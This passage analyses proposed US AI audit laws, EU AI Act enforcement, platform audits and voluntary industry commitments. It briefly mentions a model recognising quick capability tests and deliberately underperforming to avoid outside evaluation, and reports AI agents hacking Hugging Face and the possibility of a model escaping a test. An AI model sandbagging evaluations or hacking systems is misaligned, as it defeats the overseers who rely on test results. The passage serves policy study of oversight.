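A developer counts as "large" if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, over the past three years, has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Large developers must hire a third party every year to check whether they followed their own safety frameworks. A developer of such a model that earned $100 million and spent $2 billion on AI over those three years would be covered, although its revenue is far too low for the Illinois audit requirement to apply.

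Much of this clause matches the Illinois law almost word for word, including the rule that lets developers restrict auditors' note-taking, but there are useful additions. The auditor may have access to "personnel" and "systems" as well as documents, which should allow interviews and probably tests of the model. A new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a developer could not pass an audit by writing itself an easy framework. The maximum penalty of $1 million applies to each day of a violation, so a developer that refused an audit for a month could owe about $30 million, compared with at most $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

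A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also hire a licensed IVO to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. This substantive audit includes models that only the company's own staff use. The IVO must report at least every six months, and within seven days if it learns that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds.

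The IVO sends each report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the company cannot edit what the government reads. The public gets a redacted version, and federal officials can ask the under secretary to review a redaction they think is too broad. The rules for the simpler compliance audit are less clear. One clause gives officials only a redacted report, while another requires the developer to send the under secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

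The under secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. This resembles the re-checking that helped keep pollution auditors honest in Gujarat, although the government would not have to do it regularly. The developer would still choose its own licensed IVO.

### What counts as acceptable risk

An IVO would have to decide whether a developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is.

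Suppose a model is expected to bring benefits worth $200 billion, and an IVO puts the chance that it causes a $10 trillion catastrophe at 1%. The expected loss is 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 3%, the expected loss is $300 billion and the model fails. Existing evaluations cannot reliably distinguish a 1% chance of catastrophe from a 3% chance, so the result would depend heavily on the IVO's judgement. At 1%, the model would pass even if the developer could cheaply reduce the risk to 0.1%, because the definition requires only that the benefits exceed the expected loss.

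The bill lets the IVOs choose the tests. Each licence applicant must propose its own benchmarks and methods, and show how it will keep them up to date. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, argues that a law should not fix one testing method when the technology changes so quickly. It also argues that competing verifiers will improve their methods if they can lose their licences for poor work.

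Because developers choose their IVO, competition could also favour the most lenient one. The main safeguard is that the under secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate protection, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. That gives an IVO a strong reason to report weaknesses. But a missed weakness may be discovered only after an accident, and the under secretary might hesitate to revoke a licence if few other IVOs were available.

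The bill makes licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. The victim would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that was merely careless could lose its licence but would owe no damages. Brundage and colleagues propose a narrower immunity that would protect only auditors who had followed good practice.

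### Powers to stop a model

Under the July bill, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if only the developer's staff use it. An IVO that discovers such a risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day.

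These procedures would have given Anthropic a written explanation and a hearing if officials had withdrawn its models in June on such grounds. The bill also makes these procedures the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. This would limit the informal use of export controls, though perhaps not by much, because officials could still cite another reason.

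The word "imminent" leaves a gap. If an IVO found a serious weakness that might cause a disaster in a year, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do, but later regulations would set the deadline for making the changes. Fathom, which otherwise praises the bill, wants the government to have more tools for closing such gaps early.

Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. Within about two weeks, Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, and the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs released a draft SAFE AI Act with the Republican Celeste Maloy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

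| Proposal | Who would check developers | Standard | Power to block a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, draft (June) | Certified IVOs, twice a year | Adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk | Fines; no clear power to halt a release | No state rules on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | A hired auditor each year; licensed IVOs for the largest developers | The developer's framework; for the largest, benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Emergency orders for imminent risks | No new state duties on transparency, audits or incident reports for frontier AI |
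| FRONTIER Act, revised (November) | IVOs | No binding federal safety standards | Yes | More protective laws survive |
| MONITOR Act | IVOs | Evaluations under a federal licensing system | Yes; every advanced model needs approval before release | More protective laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Safety standards set by the government | Yes; the commerce secretary can block a release | More protective laws survive |

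Hashim and colleagues observe that MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Unlike now, a developer would know it needed approval, and the regulator would have to receive enough of an IVO's findings to decide whether to grant it. A licence also changes who bears the burden when the evidence is unclear. An inconclusive audit could delay a release under MONITOR, because the model would need approval first, whereas the July version of FRONTIER lets the release go ahead unless the government finds an imminent risk.

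The SAFE AI Act would rely least on private auditors. Government staff would test models before a company used them internally or released them, so officials would see the results directly and no developer could choose a lenient evaluator. CAISI could limit how fast a model's capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. But the government would have to recruit evaluators from the same small pool as everyone else, and most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

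### Whether state laws would survive

The July version of FRONTIER overrides fewer state laws than the June draft did. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the draft, because states would keep their authority over matters such as child safety and privacy. But the bill would still prevent states from imposing new duties on auditing and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary names the Illinois, California and New York laws as targets, so the July version would still override the Illinois audit requirement.

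ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the override and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

Trahan's November revision would replace the override with a federal minimum. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force, and raises the question of who would decide which laws are more protective. Illinois, for example, might require an audit from a company that the federal law exempts, but give its auditor less access than the federal law would. A court could reasonably find the Illinois law stronger in one respect and weaker in another.

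### What the companies have agreed to

OpenAI has gone further than signing the accord. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, told lawmakers that the company supports the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. This was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal audit mandate, and the mandate calls for substantive audits.

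An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had not endorsed the whole bill. Its June proposal suggests that it might not support letting a government evaluator block a model's release. Khan (2026) examined the proposal clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* and found that the evaluator would not have that power. An audit could still embarrass a company or inform a later lawsuit, but the company would decide whether to release the model. OpenAI may have changed its position since then. Its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, and it has since called for mandatory national safety requirements.

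The other large developers have been less specific. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September that the large developers and safety advocates already supported third-party audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). But a company could support a yearly check of its own framework and still oppose an evaluator who can delay a launch. It is unclear how much oversight the companies would accept, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

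The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, mainly wants a single national set of rules. At a panel on 1 December, its chief executive, Matt Schruers, said lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure and which standards it would use. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he suggested drawing on standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Such standards could make audits more consistent, but waiting for them could delay an audit mandate for years.

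### Can a bill become law?

Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports a Senate majority of 56 to 44 and a House majority of at least 259 to 173. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats will need at least four Republican votes. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which would require 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives if everyone voted.

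Trump's view therefore matters a great deal. He encourages self-policing, and AP describes him as hostile to anything that might hold the industry back. In February 2026 his staff wrote to a Republican leader in Utah that they were "categorically opposed" to a state bill requiring safety plans and incident reports. The bill then died in the state senate. In December 2025 he had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Since then he has asked for early access to models, withdrawn two of them and signed an accord that foresees legislation. He is evidently willing to intervene in the industry, but he may not accept a law that also restricts his own officials.

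Even supporters of regulation doubt that Congress will act soon. At the December panel, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said he did not expect a federal AI bill to become law within a year. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September. All the current bills will lapse when the new Congress begins, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

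Audits under a new law would also take time to begin. If Congress passed the July version of FRONTIER on 1 July 2027, the rules for licensing IVOs would be due at the end of December 2027. The largest developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an IVO, so they would not have to hire one until about December 2028 at the earliest, unless the government worked faster than the bill requires. By then, the companies that signed the accord should have had auditors for two years, and Illinois should have received its first reports.

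## How does the European Union check developers' claims?

The European Union already has some of the powers that the American bills would create. Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand access to an advanced AI model, appoint experts to test it, and fine a developer that refuses. Most large Western developers have also agreed to have independent evaluators test their models, with two exceptions. By early December the Commission had sent developers formal questions, but it does not appear to have ordered any model evaluations.

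### A binding law and a voluntary code

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers companies that offer AI models in the EU, wherever they are based. It has rules for all general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and stricter rules for models with "systemic risk" (roughly, the most advanced). The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the stricter duties, which include notifying the Commission, assessing and reducing risks, and reporting serious incidents. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This threshold is a tenth of the one in Illinois, and it applies whatever the developer's revenue.

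The requirement to hire an outside evaluator comes from a Code of Practice, not from the Act itself. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. According to *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025), the Code is voluntary, and a company that signs and follows it can use it to show compliance with the Act. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show compliance another way.

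Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which requires outside evaluators, and criticised the rest for "overreach", according to TechInformed. Meta refused to sign any of the Code, calling it too restrictive and saying Europe was heading "down the wrong path". DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, are also missing from the Commission's list of signatories.

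Meta's refusal does not exempt it from the Act, but it leaves the Commission without an agreed standard for judging its compliance. If Meta tested a model only with its own staff, officials would have to show that internal testing did not meet the Act's general duty to assess risks, rather than that Meta had broken a promise.

### When a signatory needs an outside evaluator

The safety chapter requires each signatory to write a safety framework, which companies had already tried voluntarily, and to assess a model fully before putting it on the market. The text, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four risks that every assessment must cover: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of large groups or important decision-makers. The developer's own staff must test the model for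 each risk, and so must independent external evaluators unless one of two exceptions applies.

The first exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the safe reference model. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must score no higher on quick tests of its general and dangerous abilities, apart from small increases that do not materially raise the risk. The developer must also not know of any other difference that would make the new model materially riskier.

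The second exception applies if the developer looks for a qualified evaluator and fails to appoint one. It must start looking early, for example by advertising for 20 business days. If it finds nobody, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code does not specify how large that allowance should be.

An evaluator needs expertise in the risk and in testing models, and adequate information security. It must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and it must be free to reach its own conclusions. The Code does not specify whether a large fee would make an evaluator financially dependent. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, planned a workshop in July on such questions, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

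The access rules are more specific than those in Illinois. Where appropriate, the developer must let evaluators see the model's internal activity and written reasoning, and test a version with as few safeguards as possible. Evaluators should also get relevant training data, past test results, enough computing power and enough time, usually at least 20 business days. A developer that spent 20 business days advertising for evaluators and then allowed 20 for testing would need to start about eight weeks before it wanted the results.

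Developers may not store or analyse the evaluators' questions and the model's answers without permission. This makes it harder to train a model to pass a particular test, which is one form of the Volkswagen problem. But the developer may run the servers itself, so evaluators would still need a way to confirm that it was obeying the rule.

After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with few safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. They may not sue these evaluators or cut off their access for publishing their findings, as long as the evaluators follow rules on matters such as user data and public safety. A developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These protections are close to the safe harbour that Brundage and colleagues propose, but they cover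 evaluators the developer has accepted under its own published criteria, so other researchers may not benefit.

### What the regulator and the public receive

A signatory must send the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable, describes the tests and gives at least five random examples of the model's answers from each relevant test. The developer must also describe the access that outside evaluators had and explain why it chose them. If it used no outside evaluators, it must show that one of the exceptions applied. The developer may redact only what national security laws require, so European officials should see much more than the Illinois attorney general normally will.

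The developer must also include any available reports by the evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. But an evaluator might tell the developer about a serious weakness in conversation, or write a report under a contract that limits who can read it. The AI Office would then receive the developer's full test results but might not learn how the evaluator interpreted them. It could ask for that interpretation, but would first have to suspect that something was missing.

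The public is entitled only to a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The developer can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

These evaluators test the model and are not required to audit the company. Signatories must assess at least once a year whether their framework is adequate and whether they have followed it, but they can do this themselves. Illinois requires an outside check of the framework but no outside test of the model, so a developer operating in both places could face two outside reviews that barely overlap.

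### A developer that uses both exceptions

Suppose a developer has released model A after a full assessment with outside evaluators, and now wants to release model B, which is cheaper. In the developer's quick tests, B scores 61 on biology, compared with 63 for A, and slightly lower than A on general ability. On cyber offence, B scores 74, compared with 65 for A.

If the developer knows of no other reason to worry about biological weapons, it can treat B as similarly safe for that risk and skip the outside evaluation. It cannot do the same for cyber offence, so it spends 20 business days advertising for a cyber evaluator. It gets two replies, one from a firm without adequate security and one from a qualified firm with no staff free for four months. The developer appoints neither, adds a wider safety margin to its own estimate, decides that the risk is still acceptable and releases B. It explains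 all this to the AI Office in its Model Report.

This developer may have followed the Code, although no independent evaluator has tested B. The first exception is sensible in principle, because repeating a long biology evaluation on a weaker model would waste experts' scarce time. But it relies on the developer's own quick tests. If B recognised those tests and deliberately did worse, the developer might conclude that B didn't need an independent evaluation.

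Small increases could also add up. The Code does not clearly state whether B, having skipped part of the process, could serve as the reference for a third model. If it could, and each new model scored one point higher than the last, the tenth would score nine points above the first, though no single increase would look important. The requirement to consider every other known difference should prevent this, but applying it depends on the developer's judgement.

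The second exception is most likely to apply when evaluators are busiest, such as when several companies are about to release powerful models. A developer could also make its search for an evaluator fail by offering a low fee or unattractive terms. The AI Office could reject the excuse, particularly if another company had hired the same evaluator that month. No developer appears to have said publicly that it relied on either exception, but developers send their justifications to the AI Office, so outsiders might not know.

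### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office can look beyond what developers choose to report. *Article 91* (European Commission) lets the Commission demand a developer's documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. *Article 92* (European Commission) lets it evaluate the model directly, and appoint independent experts to help, if that information is not enough or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The developer must provide access to the source code if the Commission demands it.

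In July 2026, the European Commission set out the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. Officials can ask for the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which determine how it behaves), access to the computers that run it, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. They can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the officials do. An evaluator invited under the Code, by contrast, has to rely on the developer's promise not to study its tests.

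The Commission chooses the experts. The company under evaluation can object to an expert, but the Commission decides. It must consider whether the experts share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban would shrink an already small pool.

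The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, far more than any fine under the Illinois law. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, it can temporarily block a model based on preliminary evidence of a violation. Before imposing a fine, it must give the company at least 21 days to respond in writing to the Commission's preliminary findings.

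These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus delayed rules on "high-risk" AI systems until December 2027 or August 2028. The package did not postpone the enforcement powers described here.

One gap in the Act is that Article 92 does not mention interviewing staff, which METR's reviewers found useful. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office can interview people and inspect premises when it investigates certain AI systems, such as a product built by the same company as the underlying model. The Office might therefore find it easier to question engineers about a chatbot than about the model inside it.

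### The first requests

The Commission began using its powers within weeks. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Many of the questions were about copyright and training data, but developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about safety.

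In some of these questions, officials asked what access developers gave external evaluators and what the developers did about the evaluators' recommendations, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which relays a report by the news site Euractiv. The Commission has not published the answers, which could show whether companies treat outside evaluation as a real check or a formality.

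In October, press reports named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, citing Euronews, reports that the Commission considered the companies' voluntary explanations of their models' hacking incidents inadequate. At that point, the Commission had not found a violation or imposed a penalty.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers those incidents. The law generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and Hardwareluxx reports that experts therefore doubt it applies. A Commission official argued that it could apply if a model escaped from a test and affected the EU market. The answer may also affect whether officials can examine a model that only the developer's staff use.

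The European Commission describes informal technical discussions with companies as its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. These discussions may produce useful information quickly, but outsiders cannot tell what a company agreed to change or whether officials were satisfied too easily. The Commission has also raised the possibility of stronger action. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases.

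Staffing will limit how often the AI Office can go beyond discussions with developers. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the office had 145 staff in July, including 34 on its compliance team and 38 on its AI safety team. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. They had assumed that the strictest rules would cover only 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years.

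A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office and can alert it to a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also describes a secure channel for whistleblowers. An employee who knows that a developer hid an evaluator's warning could tell officials what to ask for.

Political pressure could also make the Commission cautious. When it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which helped organise a letter urging early enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Four months in, the Commission has asked questions but announced no fines under these rules.

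### Inspecting a developer or making it hire someone

The Commission can choose its own experts, decide what they examine and punish a refusal, so a developer cannot choose a lenient inspector or negotiate a narrow scope, as it could with an evaluator it hired. But the Commission has to decide to open an evaluation, and with a few dozen specialists it cannot examine every model closely. A developer might reasonably expect that most of its releases will never face a compulsory evaluation.

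Developers must hire an evaluator for each new model that does not qualify for an exception, and they pay for the evaluation. It takes place before release, when a warning is most useful. But the developer chooses the evaluator, which creates conflicts of interest, and the AI Office learns the result mainly from the developer's report.

Evaluators and the Commission could each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. If an evaluator's report left an important question open, the Commission could demand the underlying files or send its own experts. It could also repeat a few evaluations each year, much as engineering colleges re-measured pollution in Gujarat. Article 92 might not allow completely random checks, because the Commission can evaluate a model only if it lacks sufficient information or needs to investigate a systemic risk. But even occasional repeats would give evaluators and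 developers a reason to be careful.

### Lessons from audits of online platforms

The EU has more experience of compulsory audits under its Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the act, such as handling complaints properly, keeping a public archive of advertisements, and reducing risks to public health or elections.

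| Part | External evaluation under the AI Code | AI Office evaluation | Digital Services Act audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | An evaluator the developer appoints | The Commission | An auditor the platform must hire |
| What they may examine | The model's systemic risks | The model, to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk | The platform's compliance with its duties |
| What triggers it | A new model or a major change, with two exceptions | A gap in the information, or a systemic risk | A yearly duty |
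| What access it carries | Adequate access, including to the model's internals where appropriate | Up to everything employees can access | All relevant data and premises, and answers to questions |
| Who receives the findings | The developer, and the AI Office through the Model Report | The Commission | Regulators in full; the public with redactions |
| What happens on refusal | A developer that appoints nobody must justify this to the AI Office | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | A fine of up to 6% of turnover |

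The first audit reports appeared in November 2024. Large professional firms carried out many of the audits, with Ernst & Young auditing Google and Meta, KPMG auditing TikTok, and FTI Consulting auditing X. Holistic AI, a smaller company that specialises in checking AI systems, audited Wikipedia. Several reports recorded failures by the auditors' clients.

The results are hard to compare. Auditors give a separate verdict on each duty, but a single failure makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that broke one rule about its advertising archive could therefore get the same overall opinion as one that broke twenty rules. Counting failures is not much better, because auditors can divide the duties into different numbers of checks, and a minor breach counts as much as a serious one.

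Auditors also had to decide what some of the duties meant. Anyone can check whether an advertising archive exists, but the law also requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks, without defining a number or test. One auditor might look for evidence that a measure reduced harm, while another might be satisfied that the platform followed a sensible procedure. Daphne Keller, a legal scholar at Stanford, warned in 2024 that such audits could push platforms towards whatever is easiest to standardise and count, even if this does little for users.

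The Commission also investigates platforms itself rather than relying only on audits. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act, partly over the platform's advertising archive and its paid blue check marks. It had opened the investigation in December 2023 and published preliminary findings in July 2024, before the first audit reports came out. The audits may still help officials decide what to investigate next.

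Lawmakers could apply some of the EU's platform audit rules to AI. Platforms must give regulators the full audit report, publish a version with any confidential material removed, and respond within a month to an auditor's recommendations. If a platform rejects a recommendation, it must explain why and describe what it will do instead. The Illinois law does not require such a response. The platform audits also suggest that AI auditors will need agreed definitions before anyone can compare their results, particularly when a duty depends on words such as "adequate" or "acceptable".

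But platforms are easier than AI models to check from outside. Users can see whether a complaint form works, and researchers can collect posts and advertisements to test an auditor's findings. Hardly anyone outside a developer can test a model without its safeguards, so a poor AI audit might go unnoticed for much longer. A platform's complaint system may also change little from year to year, whereas a yearly AI audit could judge a model that the developer has already replaced.

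## Do voluntary commitments lead to binding rules or delay them?

The European Union adopted its AI law before its voluntary code, but in the United States voluntary pledges came first, and people disagree about whether they make legislation more or less likely. Voters and politicians might decide that a pledge makes a law unnecessary. Legislators might also copy the pledge's text and treat it as evidence that companies can work under such rules. Either way, it matters whether outsiders can check that companies keep their promises.

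### How a pledge can head off a law

People who want a law passed have to study the problem, organise supporters and lobby legislators, and they may still lose. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how companies can take advantage of this by voluntarily removing part of a harm. That leaves less for a law to achieve, so a campaign may no longer be worth its cost. The paper also found that companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals when conservation groups gained members, which made regulation a more serious threat.

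A simplified illustration with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose an industry causes 100 units of harm and a law would remove all of it. A campaign for the law has a 0.5 chance of success and would cost advocates the equivalent of 30 units. They campaign if

*p* × (*H* − *r*) > *c*

where *p* is the chance of success, *H* is the original harm, *r* is the harm the industry has already removed and *c* is the cost of the campaign. With no pledge, the expected gain is 0.5 × 100 = 50, so they go ahead. If the industry removes 40 units, the gain falls to 0.5 × 60 = 30, which no longer exceeds the cost. A smaller pledge would not have been enough to stop them.

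| Situation | Chance of success | Harm left | Expected gain | Campaign at a cost of 30? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | Yes |
| Pledge kept in full | 0.5 | 60 | 30 | No |
| Audit shows that the industry kept half its pledge | 0.5 | 80 | 40 | Yes |
| No audit; advocates think full and half compliance equally likely | 0.5 | 70 | 35 | Yes |
| Pledge kept in full, but a disaster makes a law more likely | 0.9 | 60 | 54 | Yes |

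Stopping the campaign can be a good result. The law would have removed 50 units on average, but advocates would have spent 30 to get it. If the industry keeps its pledge, it removes 40 units for certain and advocates spend nothing. The pledge becomes a problem if the industry removes only 20 units and everyone believes it has removed 40.

An audit can therefore revive the campaign if the result is bad or delay it if the result is good, which gives an industry that is keeping its promise a reason to invite auditors in. An industry with a bad result can still avoid the campaign by removing the missing 20 units before it starts.

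Real advocates rarely know these numbers, least of all for AI, where most of the harm they fear has not happened. They also disagree among themselves. But there is some evidence that pledges change what people ask for. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials. All three groups supported strict regulation less after learning about fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. If the same is true of AI, the White House accord would reduce support for a law more had Microsoft and Amazon signed it. However, the experiments measured opinions, which a legislature may not act on.

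A later economic model, in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, finds a similar trade-off. Self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delay.

### From company policies to statutes

AI companies made their first joint promises in July 2023, when seven of them agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House. Eight more companies signed in September. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the commitments amounted to three duties: making sure products are safe before release, keeping models secure, and earning public trust. The companies presented the pledge as a stopgap that they intended to follow until regulations on the same issues came into force. The July version covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time, so it excluded every model already on sale.

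Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks of their own before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They agreed to define the level at which severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders were involved in checking their risks and frameworks.

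| Date | Document | Binding? | Safety framework | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | No | Not mentioned | Some outside testing before release |
| September 2023 | Anthropic's policy | No | The company writes its own | Few at first; a yearly compliance review came later |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | No | Each company publishes one | Explain whether there are any |
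| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, under a binding law | Each signatory writes one | Outside evaluators, with two exceptions |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Yes | Large developers publish and follow one | Disclose whether there are any |
| 2026 | Illinois's SB 315 | Yes | Large developers publish and follow one | Yearly audit from 2028 |

California's legislators wrote SB 53 with developers' voluntary frameworks in mind. In the law's opening findings, they noted that major developers had already adopted and published such frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently enough. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, credits SB 53 with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

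OpenAI supports a similar national standard and, according to MultiState, calls this spread from state to state "reverse federalism". A company that already publishes a framework has little to lose from a law that requires its rivals to publish one too.

But legislators copied only some of the promises. The boldest promise in Seoul was to hold back a model whose risks a company could not control, but none of the three state laws contains a general duty to do so. A developer must do so only if it has promised to in its own framework. California and New York also dropped audit requirements from their bills, at a time when few companies had promised outside audits. Even the Illinois audit resembles the yearly compliance check that Anthropic and G42 had already accepted. The pledges led to laws, but they may also have made stricter laws harder to pass, because legislators could settle for what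 companies were already doing.

That suspicion is hard to test. Governor Newsom gave other reasons for vetoing California's stricter SB 1047, and nobody can know what would have happened to the bill if companies had made no promises.

### How well companies kept the early promises

Companies kept the 2023 commitments unevenly, as far as outsiders can tell. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored each company on what it had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, but the average was a little over half, and most companies scored zero for protecting their model weights from theft. A company with a low score may still have kept its word, since it may have good security that it prefers not to describe, but the public had no way to check.

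The Seoul commitments had a deadline, the Paris summit, so it is easier to judge whether companies met them. Homewood and colleagues counted twelve companies with a framework in May 2025, three months after the summit. Sixteen had signed in Seoul, so by that count at least four were late. The median score of 18% from Stelling and colleagues suggests that the frameworks were also of low quality.

As in the worked example, advocates could not tell whether the industry had kept all of its pledge or half of it. That may help explain why state legislators kept writing bills.

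### The chemical industry's promise

The AI pledges are too recent to show what a voluntary programme does over decades, but researchers have measured the results of Responsible Care, a programme run by the American chemical industry's main trade association. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The association's members ratified Responsible Care in October 1989, and every member had to take part.

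The programme resembled today's AI safety frameworks. It had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets and chose how to meet them. Each company assessed its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to verify it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the late 1990s the association had not expelled anyone for failing to comply.

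*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested the programme with data that companies had to report to the government. The study covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same industry.

Members were dirtier than similar companies when the programme began, and they did not improve any faster. After 1990, companies outside the programme increased their yearly rate of improvement by about 11 percentage points, while members increased theirs by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned critics' attention to companies that had not joined.

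In the main analysis, members also improved significantly more slowly than non-members, relative to their sectors. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself, before and after it joined or left, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left, so this test was weak. King and Lenox therefore advise caution about claiming that the programme did harm, but are more confident that it did not speed up members' progress.

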